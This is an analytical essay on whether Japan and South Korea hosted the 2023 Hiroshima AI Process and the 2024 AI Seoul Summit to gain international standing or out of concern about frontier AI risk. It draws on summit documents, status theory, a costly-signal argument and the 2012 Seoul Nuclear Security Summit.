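# Did Japan and South Korea Host AI Summits for Standing or from Concern about Frontier Risk?

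## The Hiroshima and Seoul meetings and what they produced

Japan and South Korea each led a round of international talks on artificial intelligence within eighteen months of ChatGPT's release in November 2022. Japan started the Hiroshima AI Process in 2023 as president of the G7, a group of seven large industrial democracies in which the European Union also takes part. By December, the process had produced a set of principles and a code of conduct for companies that build advanced AI. South Korea and the United Kingdom co-hosted the AI Seoul Summit on 21 and 22 May 2024. The summit was part of a separate series, which the British government had opened at Bletchley Park in November 2023, and its best-known result is a set of safety promises from sixteen AI companies.

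### Frontier AI and the institutes that test it

The summit series began with a concern about frontier AI. The companies that made promises in Seoul defined this as models that can do a wide variety of tasks and that match or exceed the most advanced ones in existence, according to the copy of their text in AGORA, an online collection of AI laws and policies (*Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024*, 2024). The definition sets no size or test score, so a model that qualified when the ministers met in Seoul stopped qualifying long ago.

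Frontier risk is the severe harm that such models might cause, for instance by helping someone build a weapon, enabling large cyberattacks, or escaping human control. The UK government's *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023) covers both misuse and loss of control, and singles out cybersecurity and biotechnology. Many other AI harms, such as biased hiring software, leaked personal data and copied artwork, are real problems but fall outside the category because less capable models can also cause them.

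An AI safety institute is a public body that tests advanced models and studies their risks. Its staff might give a model a long series of tasks to find out whether it could help a novice make a pathogen or break into a network, then try prompts meant to get around its safeguards, and report the results to the developer and to government. They also write test methods and guidance. An institute is usually not a regulator, so it cannot keep a model off the market, and it often depends on the developer for access. Britain announced the first one in the week before the Bletchley summit, and the United States announced its own around the time of the summit.

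### From Hiroshima to the Friends Group

The G7 leaders met in Hiroshima from 19 to 21 May 2023. Their communiqué has dozens of paragraphs on Ukraine, energy, food and health, and the AI process takes up part of paragraph 38. In it, the leaders told their ministers to set up a working group on generative AI, the kind that produces text and images, and to hold its discussions by the end of the year. They suggested that the group discuss governance, copyright and other intellectual property, transparency, disinformation, and responsible use. It was to have help from the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), which had published its own AI principles in 2019, and the Global Partnership on AI (GPAI), which runs joint projects among governments and experts.

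OECD staff wrote a report on the risks and opportunities that G7 members saw in generative AI, and the G7's digital ministers welcomed it on 7 September 2023. On 30 October, the G7 leaders welcomed the two main texts, the International Guiding Principles and the International Code of Conduct, both for organisations developing advanced AI systems, and called on those organisations to commit to the code. Under the eleven principles, developers should look for risks before and after they release a system, publish what it can and cannot do, protect it against theft and insider threats, and where feasible give users a way to recognise AI-generated content. The other principles concern research priorities, technical standards and personal data. The code covers the same topics in more detail, but according to the Government of Japan, its drafters kept some of the wording abstract so that parties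 with different views could agree on it.

The Bletchley summit, which the G7 leaders had welcomed in their statement, opened two days later, on 1 November. Twenty-eight countries and the EU endorsed the Bletchley Declaration, including China, Japan and South Korea. On the second day, the leaders of ten countries and the EU met in a smaller group with executives from the main AI companies. They backed cooperation between governments and developers on testing new models for national security and safety risks (UK government, 2023). Japan's prime minister, Fumio Kishida, joined the summit online. South Korea agreed there to co-host a "mini virtual summit" within six months, which led to the Seoul meeting, and France agreed to hold the next full summit (UK government, *Countries agree to safe and responsible development of frontier AI*, 2023).

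Meanwhile, on 1 December 2023, the G7's digital ministers adopted the Hiroshima AI Process Comprehensive Policy Framework at a video meeting chaired by Japan. It consists of the OECD report, the guiding principles, the code of conduct and a programme of joint projects. Much of this already existed. The new elements in the ministers' statement are the joint projects and a version of the principles for everyone who handles advanced AI, including users, with a twelfth principle on responsible use and digital literacy. The ministers also agreed a work plan for Italy's presidency in 2024, under which they would seek support outside the G7 and develop ways to monitor whether companies followed the code.

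That same month, Kishida announced that Japan would set up a safety institute, a step that the Japan AI Safety Institute (2025) traces to Hiroshima and Bletchley. The economy ministry (METI) announced in *Launch of AI Safety Institute* (2024) that the institute had opened on 14 February 2024 inside the Information-technology Promotion Agency, with Akiko Murakami as director and the study of evaluation methods as its first task.

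The search for support outside the G7 led to the Hiroshima AI Process Friends Group. Kishida launched it in Paris on 2 May 2024, less than three weeks before the Seoul summit, alongside an OECD ministerial meeting that Japan was chairing. Japan's Ministry of Foreign Affairs (2024) described the group as a voluntary framework for countries that support the spirit of the process, and listed 49 countries and regions as members on the first day. They included South Korea, India, Mexico, Thailand and the United Arab Emirates, but not China.

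### What Seoul produced

The AI Seoul Summit opened on 21 May with a video meeting of leaders, which South Korea's president, Yoon Suk Yeol, and Britain's prime minister, Rishi Sunak, chaired jointly. Ministers met in person the next day. South Korea's foreign ministry also held the AI Global Forum at the same place that day, with many of the same guests. The summit's agenda was wider than Bletchley's because the hosts put innovation and inclusivity alongside safety. *The AI Seoul Summit*, a briefing from the Washington research institute CSIS, found some merit in the complaint that the extra topics diluted what had set the series apart, but judged that the summit had succeeded in keeping the momentum going.

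Four documents came out of the two days.

| Document | Date in May 2024 | Who adopted it | Legal force |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seoul Declaration | 21 | Leaders of 10 countries and the EU | Political statement, not binding |
| Seoul Statement of Intent toward International Cooperation on AI Safety Science | 21 | The same leaders, as an annex to the declaration | Statement of intent, not binding |
| Frontier AI Safety Commitments | 21 | 16 companies | Voluntary promises, not binding |
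| Seoul Ministerial Statement | 22 | Ministers of 27 countries and a representative of the EU | Political statement, not binding |

The ten countries behind the first two texts were Australia, Canada, France, Germany, Italy, Japan, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States, the same ten whose leaders had formed the core group at Bletchley. In the declaration, which appears with its companion texts in the Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *The Seoul Declaration by countries attending the AI Seoul Summit* (2024), they treated safety, innovation and inclusivity as related goals. They also agreed to keep supporting the practical use of the Hiroshima code and acknowledged Japan's Friends Group, which linked the Hiroshima process to the summits. The narrower statement on safety science covers the safety institutes and similar bodies, which were to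 make their methods compatible, share information about models where appropriate and in time form an international network.

The ministers' statement had more signatories and is more specific about frontier risk. The signatories planned to work with companies and researchers on thresholds beyond which a model's risks would count as severe, and hoped to have proposals ready before the next summit, in France. China took part in the ministers' discussions but is not among the signatories listed in the UK government's *New commitment to deepen work on severe AI risks*. The Asia Pacific Foundation of Canada's *South Korea's Tech Prowess Takes Centre Stage at AI Seoul Summit* reports that Chinese representatives signed ministerial and business statements, but the official list is the better guide to who signed the ministerial one. Brazil and Ireland, which had endorsed the Bletchley Declaration,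 are also missing from the official list, while Mexico and New Zealand were new.

The companies' promises are the most concrete of the four. Each company agreed to publish a safety framework before the French summit, setting out how it would measure severe risks and at what point they would be intolerable. If no safeguard could keep a model's risks below that point, the company would not develop or deploy the model at all. The UK government's *Historic first as companies spanning North America, Asia, Europe and Middle East* (2024) lists the sixteen companies, which included OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Meta and Microsoft, along with Zhipu.ai from China and two companies from the United Arab Emirates. Two were South Korean, the internet company Naver and Samsung Electronics, and none was Japanese. Others joined later. Naver's framework is among those in *Frontier AI Safety Policies*, a register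 kept by METR, an American non-profit that tests AI models. Fourteen companies joined a separate Seoul AI Business Pledge on responsible development and sharing the benefits of AI.

The results of the Seoul and Hiroshima meetings are not legally binding. The governments used words such as "affirm", "recognize" and "plan". In the Seoul Declaration, the leaders only took note of the companies' commitments, which the companies called voluntary. The European Commission's *G7 Leaders’ Statement on the Hiroshima AI Process* (2023) also presents the Hiroshima code as voluntary. A company that breaks its commitments under either text may be embarrassed, but neither text provides for fines or inspections. In March 2024, G7 ministers asked the OECD to develop monitoring tools for the Hiroshima code, according to *Hiroshima AI Process* by the Center for AI and Digital Policy (CAIDP), an American advocacy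 group. The resulting reporting scheme relies on companies to describe their own practices.

At the leaders' session, Yoon also promised a South Korean safety institute, as The Asia Business Daily's *President Yoon* reported. The institute opened in November 2024 within a state-funded electronics research institute. The next summits took place in Paris in February 2025 and in Delhi in February 2026.

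### Who was in charge, then and since

Kishida remained Japan's prime minister from the Hiroshima summit through the Seoul summit, and several ministries shared the work under him. The Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications (MIC), which handles telecommunications, led on the Hiroshima process, and its minister, Junji Suzuki, chaired the AI discussion that produced the December framework. Taro Kono, the minister for digital transformation, chaired a parallel discussion on data flows, and METI was the third host ministry, according to MIC's *Results of the G7 Digital Technology Ministers' Meeting* (2023). Takeaki Matsumoto had replaced Suzuki by the time the Friends Group launched. The foreign ministry handles the diplomatic side, and its *AI Diplomacy* still presents the Hiroshima process first among Japan's efforts.

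In South Korea, the Ministry of Science and ICT took the lead. Its minister, Lee Jong-ho, co-chaired the ministers' session with his British counterpart, Michelle Donelan, according to the programme in the UK government's *AI Seoul Summit* (2024). The foreign ministry ran the AI Global Forum and the welcome reception.

Neither leader stayed in office long afterwards. Kishida stepped down, and Shigeru Ishiba succeeded him on 1 October 2024. Sanae Takaichi followed Ishiba on 21 October 2025. All three belong to the Liberal Democratic Party. In South Korea, Yoon declared martial law on 3 December 2024, the National Assembly impeached him eleven days later, and the Constitutional Court removed him from office on 4 April 2025. Lee Jae-myung, of the rival Democratic Party, won the election on 3 June and took office the next day. A shift in South Korean AI policy after mid-2025 may therefore reflect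 a new party in power, an explanation that is harder to apply to Japan.

Why did Japan and South Korea take the lead on AI in 2023 and 2024, and what does the answer imply about the policy each has followed since?

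## The status thesis, premise by premise

The status thesis holds that Japan and South Korea hosted the summits because they wanted other countries to recognise them as makers of the rules for AI, and that fear of frontier AI had little to do with it. Since the summits, both governments have emphasised promoting AI through subsidies, computing power, lighter rules and public use. If neither acted out of fear in 2023 and 2024, then neither had a safety commitment to abandon, and promotion is what they wanted all along.

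As an argument, the thesis runs as follows:

1. Motive: each government led its AI meetings mainly to gain standing.
2. Weak conviction: each government's frontier-risk conviction was absent, or too weak to change its policy.
3. Matching priorities: each government's priorities after the summits match its priorities before them.
4. Conclusion: the later emphasis on promotion is therefore continuity and not a retreat from safety.

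Frontier-risk conviction is a government's belief that frontier risk is serious enough to justify sacrifices it would otherwise avoid. A minister who sincerely thinks that some future model could help a terrorist make a pathogen, but won't spend money or annoy a large company because of it, is concerned but lacks conviction. The weak-conviction premise can also be stated as a counterfactual: if the government had thought frontier risk was negligible, it would have backed much the same texts, laws and budgets.

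The motive premise gives the thesis its name, but the argument depends on it least. If South Korea had hosted its summit to sell memory chips, the conclusion would still follow as long as the government lacked conviction about frontier risk and its priorities did not change. Matching priorities are not enough by themselves. A government could have cared mostly about promotion in 2021, become alarmed about frontier models in 2023 and returned to promotion by 2026. Comparing 2021 with 2026 would show no change, even though the government had retreated. Only the weak-conviction premise rules this out, and it is the hardest of the three to establish.

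A government can want standing and also fear frontier risk, so showing the first motive doesn't rule out the second. The word "mainly" in the motive premise leaves room for a lesser motive that still changes policy. Fear even gives a government an extra reason to want standing, since a country without influence can do little about models built abroad. In *Korea's role is essential in slowing down relentless global race in AI*, Miailhe, who runs a group that brings governments and AI companies together on safety, urges South Korea to use its standing this way. He wants middle powers (states without great-power weight but with enough capacity to shape international rules) to build coalitions around shared safety tests and common reporting of serious incidents, and he thinks South Korea can call meetings for this purpose without seeming to seek dominance. His article is advocacy and isn't evidence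 of what Seoul wanted in 2024, but it does show that a government could coherently pursue standing out of concern about risk.

### Standing and the motives that resemble it

Standing is a country's recognised rank among other countries. A government cannot give itself standing, because standing depends on what other governments believe and on what each of them thinks the rest believe. Sometimes others confer it through a role. In October 2026, for instance, South Korea's ambassador to the United Nations became co-chair of a UN initiative on AI cooperation, according to The Korea Herald's *S. Korea's UN envoy named co-chair of global AI governance dialogue* (2026).

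Much of the academic work on status borrows from social psychology. *Status Seekers* (Larson and Shevchenko 2010) explains Chinese and Russian foreign policy after the Cold War with social identity theory, which holds that groups strive for a distinctive and positive identity. According to their book, *Quest for Status*, a country seeking recognition can emulate those ranked above it in the hope of joining them, compete with them on their own ground, or be creative and seek admiration for something else. Japan and South Korea could not match the best American models in 2023, so seeking a reputation for good AI rules would have been a creative route. South Korea's safety institute, which followed the British and American ones, looks more like emulation. The theory fits these cases loosely, because Larson and Shevchenko were writing about two large powers outside the liberal Western community,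 while Japan and South Korea are American allies.

Jonathan Renshon, whose book *Fighting for Status* was the subject of an H-Diplo/ISSF roundtable, argues that states compare themselves mainly with a local group of peers, and that dissatisfaction with their standing in this group predicts conflict better than dissatisfaction with their place in the world as a whole. His evidence concerns wars and military disputes, so it can only suggest where to look for status motives in summit hosting. It does suggest that Japan wanted to keep its rank, while South Korea wanted to gain one. Japan was already the G7's only Asian member, and it held the presidency in 2023 by rotation, but it chose to make AI a theme. South Korea is outside the G7, but it sat beside all seven members in the core group at Bletchley and Seoul.

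The literature on middle powers helps to explain why either country might have picked AI. *Relocating Middle Powers* (Cooper, Higgott and Nossal, 2007) studied Australia and Canada. Higgott (2026) recalls that it defined middle powers by what they did and how they did it, whereas others had used size or location. A middle power in this sense works through institutions and coalitions to solve a specific problem by consensus. Cooper called this "niche diplomacy", in which a state that cannot lead on everything picks an issue where it has some skill or credibility. Higgott now thinks middle powers were never as good citizens as the model implied. He is unsure how widely the label applies, but allows that Japan and South Korea could arguably both count.

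A country's choice of niche does not show its motive. *The Niche Diplomacy of Asian Middle Powers*, a volume on four East Asian countries, describes peacebuilding and development work that raised each country's profile, served its national interest and helped its neighbours. If AI governance is a similar niche, a government could both gain standing from it and make frontier models a little safer.

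Several other motives would also lead a government to host, and it is easy to mistake them for a desire for standing.

Rule-setting influence is the power to change what the rules say. A government can have this influence without standing if it quietly gets its preferred wording into a technical standard. Chairing a meeting whose text others have written gives it standing but not much influence. A useful test of which a government values more is whether it would prefer a weaker text with its city's name on it or a stronger one credited to another country.

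Commercial interest is a wish to help one's own companies. Japan's Ministry of Foreign Affairs says on its AI diplomacy page that competition in AI now directly affects national power, and in the next paragraph it combines safe AI governance with the worldwide expansion of Japan's AI business. For South Korea, the Asia Pacific Foundation of Canada's *President Yoon at Seoul AI Summit 2024* notes that the ministers' statement included the host's vision for energy efficiency in AI and semiconductors. That topic is worthwhile, but it is also commercially convenient for South Korea, which sells chips.

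A government that hosts a summit because a partner would like it to is managing an alliance. Japan and South Korea both depend on the United States for their security, and Britain needed a partner to keep its summit series going in 2024. A government with this motive would lose interest if its partner did, regardless of any change in its own rank.

Domestic prestige is admiration from one's own voters. Beaumont, in a doctoral thesis on international status, argues that governments can use claims about status to justify a policy at home whether or not anyone abroad recognises them. South Korea's recent change of slogan fits this argument. Yoon's government called the country a "global pivotal state". Chatham House, a London research institute, reports that his successor dropped the phrase partly to distinguish himself from Yoon to a domestic audience, but kept an outward-looking foreign policy.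 The slogan changed with electoral needs, although South Korea's rank abroad had hardly changed.

### Who comes closest to holding the thesis

None of the works closest to the status thesis makes all of its claims. *Middle Powers in Global AI Governance* (2026), a paper for a British conference, compares the United Kingdom and South Korea and treats AI governance as a new arena in which states compete and assert leadership. It attributes each government's position to domestic priorities and the need to respond to the major powers' proposals. This is close to the premise about motive, but the paper's abstract does not deny that either government feared frontier AI.

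Chatham House also comes close to the status thesis. It interprets South Korea's habit of hosting global summits as a sign of its ambition to become a global power. Its main example is the 2025 Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation (APEC) meeting in Gyeongju, where the government planned to stress AI and supply chains. But the analysis doesn't discuss frontier risk, so it supports a claim about why South Korea likes to host and neither supports nor undermines the weak-conviction premise. Both works are about South Korea. For Japan, the foreign ministry's remark about national power suggests a status motive, but the ministry also mentions the risks of AI in the same paragraph, so the paragraph can't be cited as evidence for status alone.

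The status thesis therefore combines an interpretation of summit diplomacy, which several authors partly share, with a stronger claim about what governments did not believe.

### Why hosting reveals so little

A government that wants standing and a government that fears frontier AI will both host a summit if they get the chance, and both will speak warmly of safety. If anything, the one that wants standing has to be more eloquent, because it would lose the respect it was after if it seemed uninterested in the summit's subject.

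In his message to the Seoul summit, published by the Ministry of Foreign Affairs of Japan (2024), Kishida wrote of an urgent need for international governance to reduce the risks of AI. His example was disinformation, which much less capable models can also produce. A prime minister preoccupied with frontier risk would probably have picked a different example. Still, disinformation was a widespread concern in a year full of elections, and a single example in a short message is weak evidence. The AI Seoul Summit's *Seoul Declaration for safe, innovative and inclusive AI* (2024) begins with AI's "unprecedented advancements" and its effects on economies and societies, wording that both enthusiasts and pessimists about AI could accept.

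One way round the problem is to look for costly signals. A costly signal is an act that a government would be unlikely to undertake unless it held the belief the act expresses. Suppose that an act costs a government *c*, brings it standing and other side benefits worth *s*, and reduces frontier risk by an amount that the government values at *r*. The government will act when

*s* + *r* > *c*.

If *s* alone is greater than *c*, the act is worthwhile for the government even when *r* is zero, so an observer who sees it learns nothing about *r*. This is probably the usual case for a well-attended summit. If *c* is greater than *s*, a government that acts must value the reduction in risk at more than *c* − *s*.

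The amount a government spends is therefore a poor test of its motive, because an expensive summit also brings attention. A much smaller sum spent on engineers who test models is better evidence of concern about risk, because it brings so little recognition. The best evidence comes from actions that burden a government without raising its standing, such as quarreling with a large domestic company or supporting a strict text when another country will get the credit.

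The formula also shows why a missing signal is weaker evidence than one a government has sent. When a government does nothing, we can conclude only that *s* + *r* fell short of *c*. Perhaps *c* was very high, or a parliament blocked the act. *r* may also have been low even if the government was afraid, because *r* is the value of the reduction the act would achieve, not the size of the fear. A middle power such as Japan or South Korea might be very afraid of frontier models and still think its own laws would hardly affect companies in California. From outside, it would look much like a government that did not believe in the risk.

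### What each motive predicts

The two motives come apart in five kinds of evidence.

| Evidence | If the government mainly wanted standing and had little conviction | If it had frontier-risk conviction | What fits both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Officials' statements | Stress on leadership, on being first and on who attended; risks stay general | Specific frontier risks, named at home as well as abroad, and before any offer to host | Warm words about safety |
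| Texts and laws | Broad wording that many countries can sign; few duties for companies at home | Thresholds, tests and enforceable duties, even where domestic companies object | A non-binding declaration that mentions severe risks |
| Budgets | Money for the event; a safety institute that stays small once the guests have left | Lasting money for staff, computing power and tests, which survives budget cuts | Some money for a safety institute; large sums for promotion |
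| Ministers' priorities | Safety drops out of plans and speeches soon after the summit | Safety keeps a minister's attention through changes of office | A burst of activity around the summit |
| Conduct when another country hosts | Interest follows the role: a thinner delegation, or a focus on seats, titles and the next chance to host | The same safety demands whoever is in the chair, and promises kept without an audience | Attendance and a signature |

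Large sums for promotion appear in the last column because a government can believe in frontier risk and still want an AI industry. It may even think it needs one to have a say in how others build AI. Promotion is evidence against conviction only if it displaces safety, for example if ministers take staff from a testing programme or repeal a safety duty to attract investment. The matching-priorities premise must also be checked against plans and budgets from before ChatGPT, because a policy that looks like a retreat in 2026 may predate the summits.

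Weak evidence of concern about frontier risk also doesn't prove that standing was the motive, because a government that wanted to sell chips or please Washington would often fail the same tests. The motive premise needs positive evidence, such as officials fighting for a title or giving up content in exchange for recognition.

The table also treats each government as if it had a single motive. Ward (2019), in *Logics of stratified identity management in world politics*, criticizes much of the research on status for applying findings about individuals to whole states. The objection is fair here because more than one ministry was involved in the work in each country. Diplomats might have wanted a successful meeting while engineers in a safety institute worried about what the models could do. It is therefore better to ask whose view determined the laws and funding.

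### The Seoul nuclear summit of 2012

South Korea had hosted a summit on a dangerous technology before, when leaders met in Seoul on 26 and 27 March 2012 for the second Nuclear Security Summit. Barack Obama had started the series in Washington in 2010, a year after he called for an international effort to secure all the world's vulnerable nuclear material within four years. Nuclear security means keeping uranium, plutonium and other radioactive material away from terrorists and smugglers. The Seoul summit is a hard case for the tests because South Korea plainly wanted standing and also bordered a hostile state with nuclear weapons.

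Jun (2012), in *Road to the 2012 Seoul Nuclear Security Summit*, recounts that Obama telephoned South Korea's president, Lee Myung-bak, on 1 April 2010, less than two weeks before the Washington summit, to ask him to host the next one. Russia had been Obama's first choice and had declined. Lee was positive but did not commit himself, and his government accepted on 9 April. *The Seoul Nuclear Summit* gives Lee's eagerness to raise Seoul's standing as a reason why South Korea was chosen. It also says that most of the leaders who had gathered in Washington cared little about nuclear security and wanted to please a popular new American president.

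South Korean officials were open about their interest in rank. McGoldrick's *2012 Nuclear Security Summit and South Korean Nuclear Interests* quotes the foreign ministry calling the choice of Seoul "a clear demonstration of Korea's elevated international standing". Jun, who had worked in the presidential office in the 1990s, reports a longer explanation from the government's chief negotiator, Kim Bong-hyeon. Kim first cited the danger nuclear terrorism poses to every country, and then South Korea's leading status. But when Jun sums up why the summit mattered, he mentions only status.

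The government had other reasons to host too. South Korea had agreed in December 2009 to build four reactors in the United Arab Emirates for $20 billion, and the Korea Economic Institute's *The Seoul Nuclear Security Summit* describes the meeting as a showcase for a nuclear industry that increasingly looked to foreign markets. McGoldrick adds that Seoul hoped to win back public trust in nuclear power after the Fukushima accident. He says it also hoped to persuade the United States to let it enrich and reprocess American-supplied nuclear material, though he doubted that hosting would help with this.

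South Korea had a real security stake, but not quite in the summit's subject. North Korea tested a nuclear device on 25 May 2009. Dalton (2015), in *Nuclear Governance*, points out that South Korea joined the Proliferation Security Initiative, whose members try to intercept illicit shipments of nuclear goods, the next day. Nobody had yet offered Seoul a summit, so the prestige of hosting one cannot explain that decision. But North Korea's programme was not on the summit's agenda in 2012. South Korea had no nuclear weapons or weapons-usable material of its own, and foreign experts wondered why a country with so little terrorism should care about nuclear terrorism. Shin Chang-hoon (신창훈), in *2014년 헤이그 핵안보정상회의와 우리의 책무* ("The 2014 Hague Nuclear Security Summit and Our Responsibilities"), answers that the Fukushima accident showed that someone who cut the power supply to a reactor could cause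 a disaster. South Korea was running 23 reactors in 2012. But the accident happened in March 2011, eleven months after Seoul had agreed to host, so it could not have been the reason Seoul agreed.

A government may be sincerely worried about disinformation or job losses from AI and have no particular view about frontier risk, just as South Korea could fear North Korea's nuclear weapons without worrying about stolen uranium.

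As host, South Korea drafted the communiqué, and its negotiator proposed that national commitments remain voluntary and that the summit create no new regime. A host that mainly wanted a smooth event would have made these proposals, but so would a realist who knew how little 50 or so governments could agree on. South Korea also wanted to discuss the safety of nuclear plants, perhaps as much for domestic political reasons as from conviction, given what McGoldrick reports about public trust in nuclear power. Despite some opposition, the negotiators included the topic where it overlapped with security. According to the Korea Economic Institute, Seoul favoured a more ambitious future for the series after the summit than Washington did, which would fit either a government that believed in the cause or one that had enjoyed the prominence of hosting.

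Ratification ought to be a better test, since it takes legal work and earns little praise. In the Seoul communiqué, leaders urged countries to speed up their approval of a 2005 amendment to the main treaty on protecting nuclear material, so that it could take effect by 2014. Shortly before the next summit, in The Hague two years later, Arms Control Today reported that 17 of the 53 participating countries had not ratified it. South Korea was also late to ratify. Its parliament had approved both the amendment and a separate convention on nuclear terrorism at the end of 2011, but Shin noted about five months before the Hague summit that the government had completed neither ratification and had not said why.

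Shin asked whether South Korea had ever been interested in nuclear security, or only in holding a successful summit. The officials and experts who had worked on it so energetically had disappeared from the field, and the government was telling the public nothing about the next one. In 2012, by contrast, broadcasters had carried advertisements announcing that the leaders of 53 countries were coming to Seoul to save the Earth. Experts by then called the United States, South Korea and the Netherlands a "troika" of past and coming hosts. Shin thought South Korea's president should stand beside the Dutch prime minister in the group photograph at The Hague, but he warned that belonging to the troika had to mean more than appearing in a picture. A later assessment from South Korea's Asan Institute similarly found that the 2012 summit was well run but too concerned with form, and that South Korea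 had put the link between nuclear safety and security on the agenda but, regrettably, failed to lead the discussion. In the terms used above, South Korea had gained standing without much rule-setting influence.

The missing ratifications are weaker evidence than they look. The United States, which started the summits, had not ratified either. The Belfer Center attributes this partly to a lack of sustained attention from the Obama administration and Congress, although the administration had wanted the legislation passed before the first summit. A government's failure to ratify therefore does not show that it never believed in the risk.

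South Korea did eventually follow through. Its *National Progress Report* to the 2016 Nuclear Security Summit records that it ratified both agreements in May 2014, after writing them into national law. It had given $1 million a year to the International Atomic Energy Agency's nuclear security fund since 2012. It had also opened a training academy in February 2014, which taught more than 3,200 people in about two years, and had invited the agency to send experts to review its security arrangements. Governments write such reports to look good, and some entries, such as the chairmanship of a UN Security Council committee, themselves brought standing. A million dollars is also very little for a country as wealthy as South Korea. But mandatory exercises with mock attackers at nuclear plants are harder to explain as a bid for standing.

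South Korea's conduct at The Hague in March 2014 fits more than one motive. *'NK could be next Chernobyl'* (Kim, 2014) reports that President Park Geun-hye, who had succeeded Lee, warned the opening session that North Korea might pass nuclear weapons to terrorists, and proposed the North's disarmament as a pilot for a world without nuclear weapons. She connected the summit's subject to the danger her country actually feared, and she also used another government's meeting to press a national cause.

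An observer who applied the tests in late 2013 would have agreed with Shin and doubted that South Korea had ever cared about nuclear security. By 2016, the same observer would have had to concede that it cared somewhat, and that it had also wanted standing. The ratifications came twenty-six months after the nuclear summit. That much time had passed since the G7 meeting in Hiroshima by July 2025, and since the AI Seoul Summit by July 2026, so slow paperwork is now a weaker excuse for either government than it was for South Korea in 2013.

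## What Japanese officials said they wanted from the Hiroshima process

Japan held the G7 presidency in 2023 because it was next in the rotation, having last held it in 2016, so hosting alone doesn't reveal a motive. But the country holding the presidency has considerable freedom to set the agenda, and defenders of the status thesis have to explain why Japan used that freedom to put generative AI before the leaders.

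### How generative AI reached the agenda

Japan's ruling politicians first treated ChatGPT as an economic opportunity. By the end of March 2023, a Liberal Democratic Party (自民党) project team had drafted the party's *AI ホワイトペーパー* (2023) ("AI White Paper"), which says that foundation models, the large general-purpose models behind chatbots like ChatGPT, could trigger new growth. The party's April summary, *AI ホワイトペーパー（要旨）* (2023), identifies the dangers as plausible falsehoods and sophisticated fakes.

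On 10 April, Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, visited Kishida. Seiji Kihara, then deputy chief cabinet secretary, sat in on the meeting. He pointed out to voters in his newsletter, 木原誠二後援会's *せいじ便り* (2023), that Kishida was the first G7 leader to meet Altman.

The G7's digital ministers met in the Japanese city of Takasaki at the end of that month and agreed to set up a forum on generative AI. Two weeks later, on 15 May, Kishida named the plan, saying he wanted to drive a "Hiroshima AI Process" (Sim, 2023, *AI programs like ChatGPT to be on G-7 agenda in Hiroshima*). The name had obvious appeal for Kishida, whose constituency is in Hiroshima. But he also raised the matter from ministers to leaders, who set a deadline at the end of the year. A prime minister would have wanted a deadline whether he was seeking results or seeking credit before Japan's presidency ended.

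Sim also describes a demonstration on 9 May, at which the AI expert Takahiro Anno spoke to Kishida in an imitation of Kishida's voice. The software needed two hours of training. It is unclear how much this influenced Kishida, but fakes became the danger he mentioned most often.

The leaders discussed AI on 19 May, over a working lunch of about 80 minutes that also covered the world economy and trade. According to the official summary in *Ｇ７広島サミット* (2023), a collection of summit papers from Japan's Cabinet Office (内閣府), Kishida's only digital request was for help in quickly creating an international framework for "Data Free Flow with Trust", a Japanese scheme for moving data across borders while protecting privacy and security. He offered Japanese money for it and presented the scheme as a means to trustworthy AI.

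None of the topics the communiqué suggested for the new process, such as copyright and disinformation, is a frontier risk, and each already applied to the chatbots of early 2023. But the leaders wrote only that the discussions "could include" these topics, so they did not exclude others. The communiqué also came before Britain announced the Bletchley summit in June, when few governments had said anything about models escaping control. Japan also did not pick the topics alone. During the negotiations, it sent the other members a questionnaire about their concerns, and false information and the manipulation of opinion ranked highest, according to Asia News Network's *G7 agrees on AI-related guidelines at ministerial meeting* (2023).

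### Leadership, industry and danger

The AI Strategy Council, a panel of eight experts from universities, business and law, first met at the prime minister's office on 11 May 2023, eight days before the Hiroshima summit. The Cabinet Office's minutes, 内閣府's *第1回 AI戦略会議 議事要旨* (2023), include written statements from several ministers. These are useful because the ministers were addressing a Japanese audience before the Hiroshima process existed.

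Several Japanese officials said that Japan should or would lead on AI. Kishida told the council that AI crosses borders and that Japan, as G7 chair, had to show leadership in building a common understanding and rules. An English report on Nordot, a news platform, presented this as a pledge that Japan would "seek to lead", but in Japanese Kishida described leadership more as a chair's duty than as an ambition. The communications minister, Takeaki Matsumoto, wrote that Japan would lead the G7's discussion of how to use generative AI and what problems it raised. In June, Kihara told his voters that the world would make AI rules "with our country taking the lead".

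The council's experts agreed, and their summary of 26 May, AI戦略会議's *AI に関する暫定的な論点整理* (2023) ("Tentative Summary of AI Issues"), puts a leading role in making international rules first among its basic principles, ahead of responding to risks. Their chair, Yutaka Matsuo, a professor at the University of Tokyo, later placed Japan in the "middle ground" between enthusiasts for AI and those who lean towards regulation. In an article published by the Government of Japan in February 2024, he said it would be important "to demonstrate Japan's leadership" while keeping the international discussion balanced.

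Most of these speakers wanted Japan to lead in making rules, which suggests a desire for influence over the rules at least as much as for standing. None of them celebrated Japan's rank as openly as South Korea's foreign ministry had celebrated its own country's before the 2012 nuclear summit. The clearest remark about standing, which was also partly a complaint about missing information, came from an expert on the council whom the minutes do not name. The expert lamented that Japan had little presence at international conferences on AI, and warned that people who stay away do not hear the latest news and do not count as players.

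Claims about benefit to industry were at least as common. The fullest came from the economy minister, Yasutoshi Nishimura, who wanted Japan to develop its own large language models as well as use foreign ones, and wrote that the Japanese have "the creativity to develop AI itself". Sanae Takaichi, then the science minister and now prime minister, warned that weak AI research could make many Japanese industries less competitive. One council member said that Japan's trade deficit in digital services had reached 4.7 trillion yen, and that the country was getting poorer as it digitised. Sim counts at least six cabinet ministers who had publicly promoted the use of ChatGPT. He also cites an unnamed government source who compared Japan to a tortoise and the countries with more advanced AI research to hares, and told the *Asahi Shimbun*, a national newspaper, that "the tortoise is overtaking the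 hares as they are resting, due to regulations".

The official who made this remark probably wasn't convinced that frontier risk was serious. Someone who thought the models were dangerous would not have been so pleased to see regulation slow other countries down. But this was one anonymous official, and others gave more weight to the dangers.

The most serious danger in the official record appears in the Cabinet Office's issues paper for the same meeting, which lists AI that teaches people how to make weapons in the same line as AI that teaches them how to commit fraud. The next example includes more sophisticated cyberattacks, which the minister for cybersecurity, Koichi Tani, also raised. The digital minister, Taro Kono, mentioned harm to democracy from errors and bias, and Takaichi was concerned about leaks of sensitive research. So in May 2023, half a year before Bletchley, Japanese officials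 told a domestic audience about misuse that could amount to frontier risk. This is only slight evidence against the weak-conviction premise, because a single line among many examples does not commit officials to anything.

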